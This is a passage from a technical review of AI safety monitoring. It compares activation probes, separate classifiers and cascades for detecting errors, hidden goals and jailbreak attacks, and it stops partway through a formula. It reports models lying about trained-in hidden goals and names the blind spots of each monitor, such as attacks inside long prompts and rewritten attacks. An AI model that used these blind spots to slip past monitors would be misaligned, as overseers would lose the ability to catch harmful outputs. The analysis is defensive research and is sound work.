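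That advantage mostly disappeared when Orgad and colleagues applied a probe to a task it hadn't been trained on. The probe then rarely beat a measure based on the output probabilities alone. The exceptions were pairs of tasks that required similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. This fits Lu's results, since what transfers between very different tasks may be the general confidence that the output probabilities also reflect.

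A probe can detect some of a model's confident mistakes. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested models on questions about financial reports and examined the answers that a model repeated in all eight samples. A linear probe detected errors among these answers with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.77, compared with 0.55 to 0.63 for the best single measure based on the output. The probe's advantage was largest when the model had read the right numbers but applied the wrong operation, or had got the sign wrong. With Qwen3-8B, a human reviewer who checked the 20% of answers that the probe rated most suspect would catch 45% of all errors, compared with 37% when the model judged its own answers. When the probe was trained on one set of financial questions and tested on another, its AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16, enough to remove its advantage.

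### Comparing the probe's answer with the model's

A probe can also predict the right answer rather than whether the model's answer is right. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave models a list of eight names, each paired with a task, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one name's task. They reshuffled the pairs for every trial, so a model could not recall the answer from training and had to use the prompt. This design rules out the explanation that Cheang and colleagues give for factual questions.

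The researchers trained a probe to predict the right task from the activations at the end of the question. When the model answered incorrectly, the probe was right about 32% of the time on average across 14 models, compared with 12.5% for picking one of the eight listed tasks at random. The probe's prediction also changed when the researchers asked about a different name in the same list, so it was not just detecting which tasks were in the prompt.

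To detect errors, they compared the probe's prediction with the model's output:

$$c = \begin{cases} +p & \text{if the probe and the model give the same answer} \\ -p & \text{if they give different answers} \end{cases}$$

Here $p$ is the probe's confidence in its prediction. If the probe predicts "paint" with a confidence of 0.8 and the model answers "paint", the score is 0.8. If the model answers "sweep", the score is −0.8, which suggests an error. If the probe and the model both wrongly choose "sweep", the score is high and the method misses the error.

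Across 16 models, the score detected errors better than the model's own confidence, by an average of 0.079 AUROC. The comparison was essential, because the probe's confidence alone gave no measurable improvement. In another test on six models, the researchers trained the probe once and then changed the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of it. Without retraining, the probe still beat the model's confidence by an average of 0.100 AUROC. When they combined two of these changes, it kept its advantage on five of the six models.

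The advantage was less clear against entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible answers. The average gain was 0.025, and the uncertainty range included zero. The task is also artificial, with one-word answers from a fixed list. When a later instruction changed one of the pairs, or a pair applied only in part of the text, the probe recovered little from the model's failures. Two of the most accurate models made too few errors for Ravulapalli and colleagues to measure how often the probe was right on those errors.

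### When the output works as well

Output confidence, the probability a model assigns to its own answer, is often a strong alternative to a probe for detecting errors. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with between 117 million and 7 billion parameters on 500 trivia questions. Output confidence detected errors better than the probe did in five of the seven, including every model with at least 410 million parameters, by 0.023 to 0.101 AUROC. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe scored 0.671 and output confidence 0.752. The probe did better on two small models, which each answered fewer than 14% of the questions correctly.

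Orgad and colleagues got the opposite result on questions from the same collection, and the position of the probe may explain part of the difference. Their best probe took its input from the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Blaenavon" within a longer sentence. On Mistral, moving the probe to the end of the question lowered its AUROC from 0.85 to 0.76, close to the best output measure's 0.75. Roy and colleagues used a fixed position, from just before the answer to four tokens into it, which may miss the most informative token. They also had only 500 questions to train and test each probe.

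A probe can be useful even when it is less accurate than output confidence, because it can work before the model writes anything. Output confidence is available only once an answer exists. A service could use the early warning to look up the facts first or send the question to a person.

A probe may detect an error that developers cannot correct by changing the model's activations. Roy and colleagues added their probe's direction to the activations at six strengths in each model, and none of the 42 combinations of model and strength turned a wrong answer into a right one. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result for written reasoning, where activations predicted errors that the text did not reveal, but four ways of changing the activations failed to help. In the name-and-task experiment, by contrast, pushing the activations towards the probe's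 answer raised accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points across eight models. That probe identified a specific right answer, which a general direction for "wrong" does not provide.

### Which errors a probe shares with the model

A probe can detect an error if the model's computation differs from the one that produces right answers. When Llama guesses the father of an obscure person, little information flows from the name to the answer, and a probe can detect this. When a model mixes up two names on a list, the right pairing may still be present in its activations. A false association is much harder to detect, because the model recalls something about the person just as it would for a true answer.

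The difference also has to predict whether the final answer is wrong. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) found that a linear probe detected corrupted context almost perfectly but did not predict whether the final answer was wrong. A model can recover from a bad input or make a mistake with a good one, so a probe that detects unusual inputs may raise many alarms and still miss the errors.

Even when the activations contain a usable signal of correctness, a probe may learn the model's own judgement of an answer instead. A developer can check for this by collecting right answers that the model rejects and wrong answers that it endorses, then testing whether the probe ranks the right ones higher. If the probe fails, it may not be enough to balance the training data across the four combinations of right or wrong and endorsed or rejected. Lu's correctness part already weights these combinations equally,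 and it still failed within a single subject in seven of eight cases. But those directions were simple differences of means, and Lu did not test whether a more flexible probe would do better if trained on answers that the model misjudges.

Most of these results are AUROCs, which don't give a coincident-failure ratio. The results also don't show how a monitor using other evidence, such as another model's activations, would do on the same errors. For false associations, Cheang and colleagues recommend checking answers against outside sources. A second language model may have learned the same association from similar text, but Obama's birth certificate would still give his birthplace as Honolulu.

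## Whether a model's own activations tell a monitor more than outside evidence

A monitor that works from a model's own activations risks failing on the same inputs as the model. Apart from the monitor needing little compute, the best reason to accept that risk would be that the activations contain information no outside monitor can get. If predictions from another model's activations, or from the text itself, were equally good, a developer could use those instead and avoid some of the shared failures.

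How much a model's activations can add to outside evidence depends on what the monitor has to predict. Any capable model can judge whether a request asks for help with a weapon, because that depends on the request. But the wording of a question about where a minor politician was born doesn't reveal whether a particular model knows the answer, which depends on what that model learned in training.

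### A model's own activations against another model's

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, treat a model's activations for a question as a combination of public and private information:

$$h \approx z_{\text{public}} \oplus z_{\text{private}}$$

The public part is what any model could extract from the question, such as its subject. The private part is specific to one model, such as whether it has recalled the answer.

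One experiment tested whether private information in a model's activations helps predict whether the model will answer correctly. It used three models of similar size, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Probes were trained to predict whether one of these models, say Qwen, would answer a question correctly. One probe used Qwen's own activations, and others used Llama's or Gemma's activations for the same question. All the probes used activations from the last token of the question, before any answer was generated. If Qwen's activations contain private information about whether it will be right, the probe trained on them should predict Qwen's correctness better than the others. The experiment covered three datasets of factual questions (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two of maths problems (MATH and GSM1K).

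On the full test sets, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. On factual questions, only Gemma's own probe had a lead. Gemma's activations were also unusually good at predicting whether the other models would be right, so its lead probably reflects better representations of the questions in general. When Ashuach and colleagues added the larger Qwen3-32B, the difference between a model's own probe and the best outside probe ranged from −0.014 to +0.021 AUROC on the factual sets.

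### How agreement hides the difference

Llama and Qwen were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths problems. A probe on Llama can therefore predict Qwen's success fairly well by detecting whether Llama knows the answer, even without information about Qwen.

Suppose two probes predict whether Qwen will be right, with these invented accuracies:

| Probe | Questions where the models agree (80%) | Questions where they disagree (20%) | All questions |
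|---|---|---|---|
| On Qwen's activations | 70% | 56% | 67.2% |
| On Llama's activations | 71% | 50% | 66.8% |

The probe on Qwen beats the probe on Llama by six percentage points on the questions where the models disagree. Over the whole test it leads by only 0.4 points, because those questions are a minority and the probe on Llama is slightly better on the rest.

Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained the probes on all questions but compared them only where one model was right and the other wrong. A model's own probe now won in all nine combinations of model and factual collection. On maths it still had no advantage. They put the factual advantage at about 5%, which is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the model's own probe closes:

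$$\frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{own}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{outside}}}{1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{outside}}}$$

If the outside probe scores 0.50 and the model's own probe scores 0.525, the model's own probe closes 5% of the gap to a perfect score of 1. With Qwen3-32B among the outside models, the gains for the three smaller models were between 0.015 and 0.034 AUROC, and two of the nine gains were not statistically significant.

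Both probes do badly on these questions. Gemma's gain on TriviaQA was 0.034, or 6.8% of the remaining distance to a perfect score, which implies that the best outside probe scored about 0.50 and Gemma's own about 0.53. By the same calculation, the models' own probes scored between roughly 0.50 and 0.57 in all nine cases. These figures are averages over layers, and at the best layers the gains ranged from 0.030 to 0.081. Even so, a developer couldn't rely on such a weak probe to decide which answers to trust.

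The comparison also handicaps the outside probe. On these questions Llama is right exactly when Qwen is wrong, so a probe that predicts whether Qwen is right from signs that Llama is right will tend to predict the wrong outcome. This may explain part of the measured advantage. But the handicap arises only if Llama's activations contain information about whether Llama is right, so it is still evidence that models have private information. It mainly makes the size of the advantage a poor guide to what a developer would gain in practice.

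The advantage on factual questions was near zero in the early layers, became reliable between a quarter and two-fifths of the way through the network, and then grew. We would expect this pattern if the advantage comes from recalling facts, and it fits Cheang and colleagues' finding that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about a person. The difficulty of a maths problem depends more on the problem itself, which any model can represent. On GSM1K the outside probes were better at most depths, although each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 of its questions.

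Much of the signal reflects the model's familiarity with the subject. When Ashuach and colleagues gave a model only the names and nouns from each factual question, probes on its own activations kept 54% to 75% of their margin over guessing. These probes used activations from before the model answered, whereas Orgad and colleagues found the strongest signal in the answer's tokens. A probe on those tokens might have a larger advantage, but an outside model could process the answer too.

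### The original run against a rerun

Comparing two models varies both the weights and the computation. Oldfield and colleagues kept the model the same and varied only the run, which shows how much information exists solely in the computation that produced the answer.

Their main task used posts by people who describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A user adds an opinion, and the model then answers yes or no. In a second task, an AI agent decides whether to accept a proposed change to some code, and the material it retrieves contains a planted instruction to accept. Let $q^*$ be the answer that the hint or instruction favours, $q$ the model's answer with it and $q_c$ the model's answer without it. The monitor has to predict

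$$y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } q = q^* \text{ and } q_c \neq q^* \\ 0 & \text{if } q = q^* \text{ and } q_c = q^* \end{cases}$$

In every case the model has given the favoured answer, and the monitor must work out whether the model would have given it anyway. The conversation doesn't settle this, so access to the model's activations ought to help.

The monitors were small sets of extra weights that switch on only after the conversation has ended. They can draw on every layer and token, so they are more flexible than a linear probe. Oldfield and colleagues tested whether the monitors could detect something absent from the text by adding a random vector to the model's activations in some conversations and subtracting it in others. The monitors learned to distinguish the two cases.

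The table gives the AUROC of each monitor. "Self-report" means asking the model, without further training, whether the hint changed its answer. "Answer margin" is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two possible answers in the original run.

| Monitor | Hint, Qwen3-14B | Hint, Qwen3-32B | Hint, Gemma-4-12B | Hint, Gemma-4-31B | Planted instruction, Qwen3-14B | Planted instruction, Gemma-4-12B |
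|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Answer margin | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Rerun on a paraphrase | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Rerun as a single message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Rerun with an added system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

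The original run's lead over the best rerun was small but fairly consistent. The largest lead was 0.014 AUROC, for Qwen3-32B on hints. Oldfield and colleagues trained each monitor five times on different splits of the data, and in 21 of 24 comparisons the 95% confidence interval for the original run's advantage lay above zero. All three exceptions involved Gemma-4-12B. One was the planted-instruction task, where the simple answer margin had the higher average score, although that data set was less than half the size of the others.

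The paraphrased reruns lost much more on the hint task, between 0.067 and 0.102 AUROC. This may be partly because the model's answer without the hint sometimes depends on the wording. Paraphrasing changed the correct label in 13% to 17% of the hint test cases and in 21% to 25% of the planted-instruction cases.

Oldfield and colleagues looked at these cases separately, using the original wording for every monitor. All the monitors did worse on them, but the original-run monitor still had the highest average score for every model, often with a much larger lead than on the full test. The answer margin, which scored nearly as well overall, was up to 0.275 AUROC lower on these cases than on the rest. The original computation therefore seems to matter most when the model's behaviour depends on details of the phrasing, and such cases are again a minority of the full test.

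The advantage also appeared in another experiment with Qwen3-14B, in which the conversations contained no hint. The monitors predicted whether adding one would change the answer, and they again did best with the original run.

Oldfield and colleagues measured accuracy but not shared failures, so it is unknown whether a monitor on a rerun would catch more of the errors that a monitor on the original run misses.

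### Activations against the words of the prompt

The easiest outside evidence to obtain is the text's vocabulary. If a probe had learned only to react to words such as "bomb", a simple classifier that counts words would do as well. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports that Wang and colleagues found this for probes that detect malicious prompts.

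Tsatsos repeated the comparison on XSTest, which contains both harmless prompts that sound dangerous and harmful prompts with the same alarming words, so vocabulary is a poor guide to harm. For example, one pair asks how to kill a Python process and how to kill a person. Tsatsos trained linear probes on four models and tested them on types of prompt absent from their training data. The probes had AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931, while the best text-only classifier, which used short sequences of characters, had 0.728. The probes outperformed it on every held-out group of prompts for every model.

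The probes' lead over the text classifier shrank on OR-Bench, a collection of toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful. The probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840 there, and the text classifier scored 0.640. At their default threshold, the probes caught 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts but also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless ones, so they partly detect whether a prompt sounds harmful.

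This comparison uses a weak form of outside evidence. A classifier trained on 450 prompts can't recognize that a Python process is software, but a second language model can. The XSTest result shows that activations contain more than vocabulary, but not that they contain anything a capable outside model couldn't infer from the same prompt.

### The dispute over privileged self-access

A language model may be able to use its own internal states to explain or predict its behaviour better than another model could. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) call this the privileged access hypothesis and report evidence for it in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, first circulated in November 2025.

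In two experiments, researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how Qwen's output would change after an intervention. When the intervention replaced some of Qwen's activations, Qwen predicted the outcome exactly in 64.0% of cases and Llama in 54.1%. When it removed a hint from a multiple-choice question, Qwen was right in 83.4% of cases and Llama in 58.1%. In another experiment, both models learned to describe what features inside Llama respond to. With 0.8% of the training data, Llama reached 71% of its final score, while Qwen reached only 35% of its final score, which was lower than Llama's.

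*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) similarly found that models' explanations of their own answers were more useful for predicting their behaviour than explanations from other models, including stronger ones.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested the hypothesis on more varied behaviour and found no evidence for it. They collected unexpected answers, mostly to prompts from real conversations, and measured which edits to the prompt changed them. In one case, Gemma misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers, but in one of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict the effect of such edits, each on 23,944 examples about itself and the same number about the other model. After training, each model predicted the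 other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

Karvonen and colleagues don't know why their result differs from that of Li and colleagues, who used almost the same pair of models. They suggest the effect may be fragile. Alternatively, varied behaviour may require more training data, because a model must learn what usually happens before a private signal can improve its predictions.

A model's advantage in describing its own features may come from similar activations instead of introspection. Li and colleagues suggest that a model explains another model better when their activations are more similar. Llama-3-8B described the features of Llama-3.1-8B as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself did, with scores of 77.0 and 76.2 out of 100. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9, but its score rose to 74.1 after the researchers trained a conversion between its activations and those of Llama-3.1-8B.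 The explaining model receives the feature as a vector, so it may do well simply because its own activations have a compatible format.

A compatible format can't explain the result for hints, because the explaining model receives only text in that case. But Qwen could predict what it would answer without the hint by working through the question again. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) raises this possibility about an earlier study in which models predicted their own behaviour. This would give Qwen an advantage over Llama, but the advantage would come from having the same weights and wouldn't require access to the original run.

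Singh and colleagues also show that a label computed from a model's activations isn't necessarily private to the model. An earlier study had used a model's activations to measure how strongly it held to a known fact when the prompt contradicted it, and had asked the model to predict the result. Singh and colleagues gave a simple classifier only the input vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome". It was right 50% of the time on cases that concerned the original fact, compared with 46% for Llama-3-70B.

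This leaves open whether a probe has access to private information. A probe reads the activations directly, without relying on the model to introspect, so it may detect something that the model can't report. Karvonen and colleagues tested the question more directly in a further experiment. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict the effects of prompt edits on Gemma-3-27B, either from the conversation alone or with one of three tools that describe Gemma's activations in words. The conversation alone gave an AUROC of 0.814, and the tools gave 0.808 to 0.812. A closer look at one tool found that its descriptions explicitly named the cause of the behaviour in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit had an effect. A probe trained for the specific task might extract more than these general-purpose tools.

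### When the text cannot settle the question

A model's activations should help a monitor most when identical text can have two correct labels. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case, in which two models deny having the same hidden goal. One has the goal and is lying, and the other is telling the truth. Without the models' written reasoning, the transcripts don't distinguish the lie from the honest denial, so a text-only monitor would have to guess. A probe trained mostly on other kinds of falsehood separated the two sets of activations with an AUROC of 0.995. In a related test, probes distinguished a model's true hidden goal from other goals with an AUROC of up to 0.997.

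The advantage of using activations was much smaller when the evidence was visible outside the model. In tests of AI agents that carried out a hidden side task, the best probe scored 0.987 and the best monitor that read the agents' actions scored 0.977. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that in earlier work, too, access to a model's internals helped less than researchers had hoped whenever the transcript was enough to determine the answer.

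Probes may be worse at detecting behaviour that arises naturally than the hidden-goal result suggests, because developers had deliberately trained the goals into the models. Karvonen and colleagues point out that such narrow training tends to leave unusual content in a model's activations, which makes the behaviour easier to detect.

An average over ordinary cases can make a probe look redundant when it has a real advantage on a few unusual ones, or adequate when it fails on them. A developer deciding whether to keep a probe alongside an outside monitor would learn more from the probe's results on cases the outside monitor gets wrong.

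A model's activations can reveal a lie because they represent something different from what the model says, but an honest mistake involves no such mismatch. In Lu's tests on answers that models had misjudged, directions meant to detect correctness tended to follow the model's own judgement. A probe can therefore draw on better information about a model than any outsider has and still miss errors that the model doesn't recognise.

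## Probes and separate classifiers tested on the same attacks

The most direct way to find out what a separate monitor adds is to run it and a probe on the same attacks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both published such comparisons in January 2026. Neither company counted the attacks that both monitors missed, but their results limit what that number could be.

### A comparison at the same false positive rate

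In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues tested three monitors on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons out of a model. One was a linear probe on every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. The other two were separate classifiers, a small one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and an extra-small one about a third of its size. All three processed the request together with the answer, and the researchers set each threshold so that the monitor refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The people who wrote the test exchanges had contributed nothing to the training data.

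An attack counted as a success if the answer was harmful and the monitor raised no alarm while the model was writing it, so the success rate measures how often the model and the monitor failed on the same attack. A language model judged harm by checking each answer against a list of key details, and further filters removed refusals. The success rate against the probe was about 1.4%, lower than the rate against the extra-small classifier and almost as low as the rate against the small one. If the 1.4% is a share of all 7,000 exchanges, about 100 got past the probe.

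This is a good result for a monitor that needs almost no compute to run, but there are three reasons for caution. First, few WildChat conversations are about chemistry or biology. The three monitors had equal false positive rates on average traffic, but the probe raised more false alarms than the classifiers on harmless scientific requests.

The second problem is that the jailbreaks may have worked on a different model from the one whose activations the probe read. Cunningham and colleagues don't say which model wrote the answers. The red-teaming campaigns they describe, in which people were paid to attack a system, targeted Claude Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5. If Opus 4 wrote an answer and the probe then read Sonnet 4's activations for the same text, the attacker had never tested the jailbreak on the model that supplied the probe's input. A probe could do better on such jailbreaks than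 on ones that had worked on its own model.

The test set may also have been harder for the separate classifiers. Text classifiers already guarded the models in the campaigns that the paper describes, so most harmful answers from those campaigns had got past a text classifier. A new text classifier is more likely than a probe to miss the same answers.

### Each monitor has its own weak spots

Kramár and colleagues compared more monitors on more kinds of input, but with less control over false positives. Their monitors had to detect requests for help with cyberattacks before the model answered. The probes read one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe they selected for further tests computes attention-weighted averages over 10-token windows and takes the highest. They trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data.

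The separate monitors were Gemini models prompted to classify the same requests. The table gives results for four monitors, with miss rates in the upper part and false positive rates in the lower part:

| | Plain linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Missed:** short attacks | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% | 16.01% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% | 13.42% |
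| Attacks spread over several turns | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% | 20.85% |
| Existing jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% | 10.64% |
| Rewritten attacks | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% | 33.87% |
| **Flagged:** ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Harmless security questions | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% | 6.71% |
| Harmless security conversations | 8.20% | 11.48% | 19.67% | 13.11% |

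The selected probe missed fewer existing jailbreaks than Flash did, but about twice as many rewritten attacks, which are harmful requests that another model had reworded. An automated grader checked that the rewritten attacks had succeeded in getting harmful answers. The other set consists of harmful requests with known jailbreaks applied, whether or not the model complied. The probe's much higher miss rate on the rewritten attacks fits Luo and colleagues' finding that a monitor of internal signals tended to miss successful attacks.

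Flash is also an unusual comparison because it is the same model that the probe monitors, reading the text in a second run. It missed only 89 of the 431 rewritten attacks, so it could recognise most of them when prompted to. The probe missed 183, and gaps in the model's ability to recognise attacks do not explain most of those misses.

Part of Flash's advantage comes from being more sensitive. It flagged 14.09% of harmless security questions, more than twice the probe's rate. Pro flagged 6.71%, the same rate as the probe, and missed 33.87% of the rewritten attacks. Its advantage over the probe on those attacks was therefore 9 percentage points, compared with 22 for Flash. Pro also missed more of the short attacks, the long ones and the existing jailbreaks than the probe did. So a different model, even a more capable one, didn't consistently detect attacks better than a probe.

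Some of the probe's misses on rewritten attacks came from its design rather than from the activations it read. The researchers also searched for better probes with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs. One of the resulting designs read the same activations as the selected probe but missed 119 of the 431 rewritten attacks (27.61%), compared with the selected probe's 183. It therefore caught at least 64 attacks that the selected probe missed. It also had lower false positive rates on three of the four harmless sets, but it missed 11.28% of existing jailbreaks, nearly five times as many as the selected probe.

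Long prompts are an even clearer case. The plain linear probe, which averages its score over all tokens, missed 99.13% of the attacks in them. The selected probe missed 3.03%, although it had also trained only on short prompts. An ordinary attention probe missed 87.88%, but one trained on long prompts missed only 1.34%. Kramár and colleagues mostly describe attention probes' problem with long inputs as false alarms, but the attention probe that missed 87.88% of the attacks in this test flagged none of the harmless long prompts.

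A separate monitor can miss the same attacks as a probe. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model that read the whole prompt in its own run, missed 55.41% of the long attacks. If a developer had paired it with the plain linear probe, the probe would also have missed nearly all of the attacks that Flash-Lite missed. The two monitors share neither weights nor activations, but both would have failed because the inputs were long.

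The plain linear probe's other results probably understate how well linear probes can work, because the researchers had tuned their training setup for larger probes. On a separate group of public datasets, their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, while ordinary logistic regression from earlier work reached about 0.95. Anthropic's probe is also linear, but it reads every layer and was trained on far more data.

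### How far the misses overlap

Monitors with different weak spots may still miss many of the same attacks. With Gemini, the overlap on the rewritten attacks could be anything from 0 to 89:

$$\max(0,\ 183 + 89 - 431) \;\le\; \text{missed by both} \;\le\; \min(183,\ 89)$$

If the two monitors' misses were independent, both would miss about 38 of the rewritten attacks. If the true number is 0, blocking a request whenever either monitor flags it would stop every rewritten attack. If it is 89, adding the probe to Flash would stop no additional attacks. Kramár and colleagues had each monitor's verdict on each attack, so they could have counted the shared misses directly.

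Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic ranked the jailbreak attempts by the scores from a probe, a small classifier and a second classifier. The probe's ranking correlated less with the small classifier's than the two classifiers' rankings did with each other. All three monitors were trained on the same pool of exchanges, so the difference probably comes from how they work. But a rank correlation doesn't determine how often two monitors miss the same attack.

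The researchers also combined monitors in pairs by averaging their scores before the sigmoid function, known as logits:

$$z = \alpha z_1 + (1-\alpha) z_2$$

They reset the threshold for each pair so that it again refused 0.1% of WildChat. The probe and the small classifier together let through the fewest attacks, substantially fewer than either alone. That pair also took less compute to run than the two classifiers together. Combining the two classifiers helped only a little.

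This is better evidence than the rank correlation because it concerns attacks that got through, but it still doesn't show how many attacks both monitors missed. Suppose, as an invented example, that each monitor alone raises an alarm above a score of 2. Harmless conversations that score high on one monitor usually score low on the other, so few have a high average. The pair can therefore use a threshold of 1.5 for the average score without more false positives, and can catch attacks that neither monitor would catch alone.

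| Attack | Probe's score | Classifier's score | Average | What catches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 2 | Probe and pair |
| B | 1 | 5 | 3 | Classifier and pair |
| C | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | Pair only |
| D | 2.2 | 0.4 | 1.3 | Probe only |
| E | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Nothing |

The pair catches A and B because the monitors miss different attacks. Each monitor on its own misses C, but the pair catches it because the monitors disagree about harmless conversations, which allows a lower threshold. Some of Anthropic's improvement could come from attacks like C, which would count as joint misses. Averaging can also miss an attack that one monitor would have caught, such as D.

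Cunningham and colleagues chose the weight $\alpha$ for each pair to minimise successful attacks on the test set itself, so every pair looks somewhat better than it would on new attacks. The effect is probably small for the probe paired with the small classifier, because equal weights did nearly as well as the best ones.

McKenzie and colleagues found a similar benefit in detecting high-stakes conversations. They fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B, a small open model, as a separate monitor. It did worse than their probe, but averaging the two scores gave a higher AUROC than either had alone. They concluded that the monitors make different types of errors. But AUROC also improves when monitors disagree about harmless conversations, so this result has the same ambiguity as Anthropic's.

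The only monitor that gained nothing from the probe was a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, the same model whose activations the probe read. This may be because the two monitors shared weights and therefore made the same errors. But the prompted Llama was also the most accurate monitor in the study, and a weaker monitor is less likely to help a strong one. The Gemini study gives some reason to prefer the second explanation, because there the probe did improve on a prompted copy of the model it read.

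In McKenzie and colleagues' study, some errors came from the probe itself. It classified a question about leaving through an emergency exit with a food delivery as high-stakes, and the classification changed when the researchers removed the word "emergency". A language model that works through the question is less likely to make that mistake. Other errors may have come from Llama, the monitored model. Humour sometimes lowered the probe's score on serious requests, and McKenzie and colleagues suggest that Llama may have misread the intent.

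An earlier paper, *Activation Monitoring*, went further and reported that the errors of probes and text classifiers were uncorrelated. If that held for missed attacks in general, a developer could multiply the two miss rates to predict how often both fail. Anthropic's result is weaker because it shows a lower correlation, not zero correlation. A finding about one set of monitors and attacks also may not apply to another.

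Research from March 2026 found that probes can also catch encoded content that text classifiers miss, and Kramár and colleagues report the same from earlier work on ciphers. But research from October 2026 found that monitors sharing a source of evidence were fooled together. Both findings suggest that a monitor's input matters, but a different input helps only if it contains evidence of the harm. In Luo and colleagues' tests, for example, an internal monitor did no better than guessing on encoded requests.

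### How a cascade uses both monitors

In the Gemini study's cascade, the probe gives each request $S$ a score $f_p(S)$, and two thresholds determine what happens next:

$$\text{verdict}(S) = \begin{cases} \text{harmless} & \text{if } f_p(S) \le \tau_1 \\ \text{the language model's verdict} & \text{if } \tau_1 < f_p(S) < \tau_2 \\ \text{harmful} & \text{if } f_p(S) \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

The probe's score alone determines the result when it is very low or very high. Requests with scores between the two thresholds go to the language model, so moving the thresholds closer together saves money by reducing how many requests it processes.

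To choose the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start from a system that sends everything to the language model, then let the probe take over from both ends. If the probe takes the $k$ requests with the lowest scores and calls them all harmless, the total error changes by

$$L(k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(\ell_-^{(i)} - \ell_{\text{LLM}}^{(i)}\right)$$

Here $\ell_-^{(i)}$ is the loss from calling request $i$ harmless, which is zero if the request is harmless, and $\ell_{\text{LLM}}^{(i)}$ is the loss from the language model's verdict. A similar sum covers the highest-scoring requests. Suppose every error has a loss of 1. If the language model would wrongly flag 3 of the 100 lowest-scoring requests and the probe would miss 1 attack that the language model would catch, then $L(100)$ is $1 - 3 = -2$. Handing those requests to the probe saves 100 calls and results in two fewer errors.

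The probe must have been right on some requests where Flash was wrong, because Kramár and colleagues' best cascade with Flash had a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Sending more requests to Flash than this cascade did made the results worse. If the probe's errors always included all of the language model's, $L$ could never be negative, and no cascade could beat the language model alone.

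Those requests may not have been attacks. The researchers' error measure weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so the cascade could have improved mostly by raising fewer false alarms. Their introduction describes the improvement as a lower miss rate, but the graph it cites shows the weighted error. The uncertainty ranges for most of the cascades also overlap. The share of requests sent to Flash is unclear because the main text gives 8% and an appendix gives about 3%.

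McKenzie and colleagues instead ranked conversations by the probe's score, sent those closest to the middle of the ranking to a language model, and averaged the two scores. A fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B did as well with 40% of the conversations as with all of them. But half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so the middle of the ranking was where the probe was least certain. On a real service nearly all traffic is harmless, so the middle would consist of ordinary conversations, and a developer would need to select conversations much closer to the top.

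### The design that Anthropic deployed

Anthropic's production system, which guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, has a single threshold for the probe. Cunningham and colleagues describe how the probe scores every exchange while the model is answering. If the score passes the threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system makes its decision from a combined score:

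$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Unlike Google's cascade, this one never blocks an answer based on the probe alone. The probe's threshold can therefore be low, because a false alarm uses a little computation and doesn't affect the user. Anthropic compares the process to passing a request up to a manager.

The company tested the system on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, which records a system's decisions without enforcing them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of queries to the second stage, which cleared more than 99% of them. The system as a whole would have refused 0.05% of queries. An earlier cascade, with a small language model as its first stage, escalated about 10% and cost eight times as much to run.

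The probe and the classifier are not equal partners in this design. An attack gets through if the probe never escalates it, or if the probe does escalate it but the combined score is too low. Let $M$ again be the event that an attack fools the model, with $t$ as the threshold for escalation and $u$ as the threshold for blocking:

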